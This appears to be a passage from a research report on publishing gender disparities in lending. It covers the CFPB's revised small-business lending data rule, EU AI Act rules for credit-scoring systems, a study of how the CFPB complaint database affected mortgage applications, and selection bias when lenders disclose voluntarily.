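The new rule also excludes farm lending, loans of $1,000 or less, and merchant cash advances, in which a business receives a lump sum in return for a share of its future sales. Lenders must still ask whether women own the business, and they must still record the sex of its main owners. Analysts will be able to compare approval rates, but they won't be able to tell whether women pay more or what reasons lenders give for refusing them.

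Lenders that reach the threshold in both 2026 and 2027 must start collecting data on 1 January 2028 and file their first reports by 1 June 2029, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026). Staff who decide on applications are generally not allowed to see the answers about sex and race.

Applicants may decline to answer, which could distort the results. Suppose a lender approves 250 of 500 applications from women and 300 of 500 from men, giving an adverse impact ratio of 0.83. If 100 of the women leave the question blank and the lender approves only 20 of them, the recorded approvals for women will be 230 of 400, and the ratio will rise to 0.96. The 2023 rule treated low response rates as a possible sign that a lender was discouraging people from answering, but the new one does not.

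The CFPB has not decided which data to publish. It plans to propose rules on publication and privacy, probably after collecting the first year's data, so customers are unlikely to see any of the data before the second half of 2029.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) summarises the Bureau's estimate of the costs and benefits. Lenders would save about $166 million to $181 million a year and face less risk to their reputations from public analysis of their data, but there would be less information for enforcing fair lending law. The Bureau evidently expects publication to matter to lenders, but its estimate is not evidence of how customers would respond.

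The Bureau also removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B in 2026, so future data could show gaps that it no longer considers violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", which means they must meet extra requirements. The relevant entry, reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It also doesn't cover models that score companies, or robo-advisers that recommend investments.

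Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a software company that sells a bank a credit-scoring system must provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. "When appropriate", these must include its performance for the groups of people on whom the bank will use it. *Article 13* doesn't require the bank to pass this information on to customers. If the bank builds the system itself, people outside the bank might never see the figures.

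These figures may also differ from the outcomes that customers care about. The software company might report that its scores rank women and men equally well, but the bank chooses the cut-off and sets the prices, so two banks using the same system could have quite different approval rates for women.

The EU's high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a private lender's system already in use by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an older scoring model for years without meeting these rules. Banks often retrain their models on new data, and it may be hard to tell when retraining counts as a significant design change.

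Equality bodies will have better access to a system's documentation than customers will. The European Union's AI Act allows public authorities that enforce non-discrimination law to obtain documentation through the Act's supervisors when they need it for their work. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, for example, could examine a system's test results without waiting for a customer to find out how a score works.

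### When complaints about banks became public

On 28 March 2013 the CFPB published a database of complaints about named banks, including 44,857 about mortgages. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, studied whether people then applied for mortgages less often at the banks with more complaints. They combined the database with data on mortgage applications from 2011 to 2015 at banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

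For each bank and county, the researchers divided the number of mortgage complaints by the number of mortgages the bank had made there in 2011. If a bank's applications fell further after 2013 in a county with many complaints per loan than in one with few, publication might be the reason, but the first county's housing market might also have weakened. The researchers therefore also compared the bank with other banks in the same county. Their method accounts for changes that affect a whole county or a whole bank, and for lasting differences in how a bank does in each county.

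A one-standard-deviation increase in published complaints was associated with 10.5 per cent fewer mortgage applications and a 9.1 per cent fall in their total value. A bank that would otherwise have received 200 applications from a county would get about 179. The fall first appeared in 2014, with no sign of it in 2013, when the complaints were published, or in the year before.

Complaints were not randomly distributed across banks, so something else might have reduced mortgage applications at the banks with the most complaints in particular counties. A local recession or a campaign against a bank would probably have affected the bank's other business too, but Dou and Roh found no similar change in small-business lending. Complaints about other products, such as credit cards, didn't explain the fall in mortgage applications either. Events that affected only a bank's mortgage business in certain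 counties could still skew their results, but they would have to coincide with the pattern of complaints in many places.

Customers seem to have had good reason to react, since banks with more complaints had lower customer satisfaction scores and faced more enforcement action over the next five years. Consumer groups and comparison websites used the database to advise people, so they didn't need to read it themselves. The effect was stronger in counties with more high-school graduates and more competition between lenders.

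Publication mainly moved applications from one large bank to another, and there was no sign that it reduced the total. The effect faded over time, perhaps because banks improved. When a bank's monthly complaints were unusually high, they returned to normal faster after publication than before.

### Would customers react to a gender gap in the same way?

A gender gap can put off some customers and may attract others, as it did in the investment experiment by Gaba and colleagues, whereas a complaint about lost paperwork or unexpected fees can put off anyone who might use the bank. If 100 women and 100 men usually apply to a lender, and publishing a gap in men's favour leads 10 women to go elsewhere and 10 more men to apply, the total will still be 200. Researchers would need to count applications from women and men separately to detect the reaction.

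Mortgage applicants are also still choosing a lender, so they can avoid one bank with little effort. Leaving a bank takes more effort for someone who already has an account or a loan there. The 10.5 per cent fall in applications is therefore a poor guide to how many existing customers a bank would lose.

When published complaints probably reflected wrongdoing by a bank, minority applicants accounted for less of the reaction. Dou and Roh suggest this was because those applicants had less access to the internet. If so, news of a disparity might not reach some of the people it harms.

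The Apple Card publicity concerned gender, but its effect on customers would be hard to isolate. The complaints began about three months after the card's launch, when the number of applications would have been changing anyway. Goldman Sachs also changed its policy on credit limits within days, so a rise or fall in applications could be due to either the complaints or the new policy. New York's regulator analysed applications made before the first complaints, so its data can't show whether women applied less often afterwards.

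Neither the UK survey nor the complaints study measured how customers respond when a real lender publishes a gender gap. The US mortgage records could help answer that question, because they identify both the lender and the applicant's sex. Researchers would also need to find out when the gap became widely known, since figures in a public file may go unnoticed for years.

### Lenders that choose to publish

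When disclosure is voluntary, lenders with good figures have more reason to publish them. Suppose ten lenders have adverse impact ratios of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and so on up to 0.98, with an average of 0.89. If only those at 0.90 or above publish, the published ratios will average 0.94 and the rest 0.84. A customer who assumes that the published figures are typical will think women fare better than they do.

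In theory, customers could treat silence as a bad sign. If they assumed that every silent lender had a ratio of 0.84, lenders with ratios of 0.86 and 0.88 would benefit from publishing too. Customers would then expect even lower ratios from the rest, and eventually all but the worst lender would have a reason to publish. But this works only if customers notice that figures are missing and understand why. Lenders can also choose to publish only the year or type of loan in which women did best.

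Selection also makes it hard to measure the effect of disclosure on trust. If customers place more trust in lenders that disclose gender disparities, the reason may be that these lenders already treated women better, explained their decisions more clearly or charged less. Comparing trust in the same lender before and after disclosure would help, but the lender might improve its service at the same time.

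Mandatory publication would avoid much of this problem. If the CFPB eventually publishes small-business lending data with lenders' names, researchers could compare lenders just above the reporting threshold of 1,000 loans a year with those just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only one has to report, unless lenders deliberately stay below the threshold.
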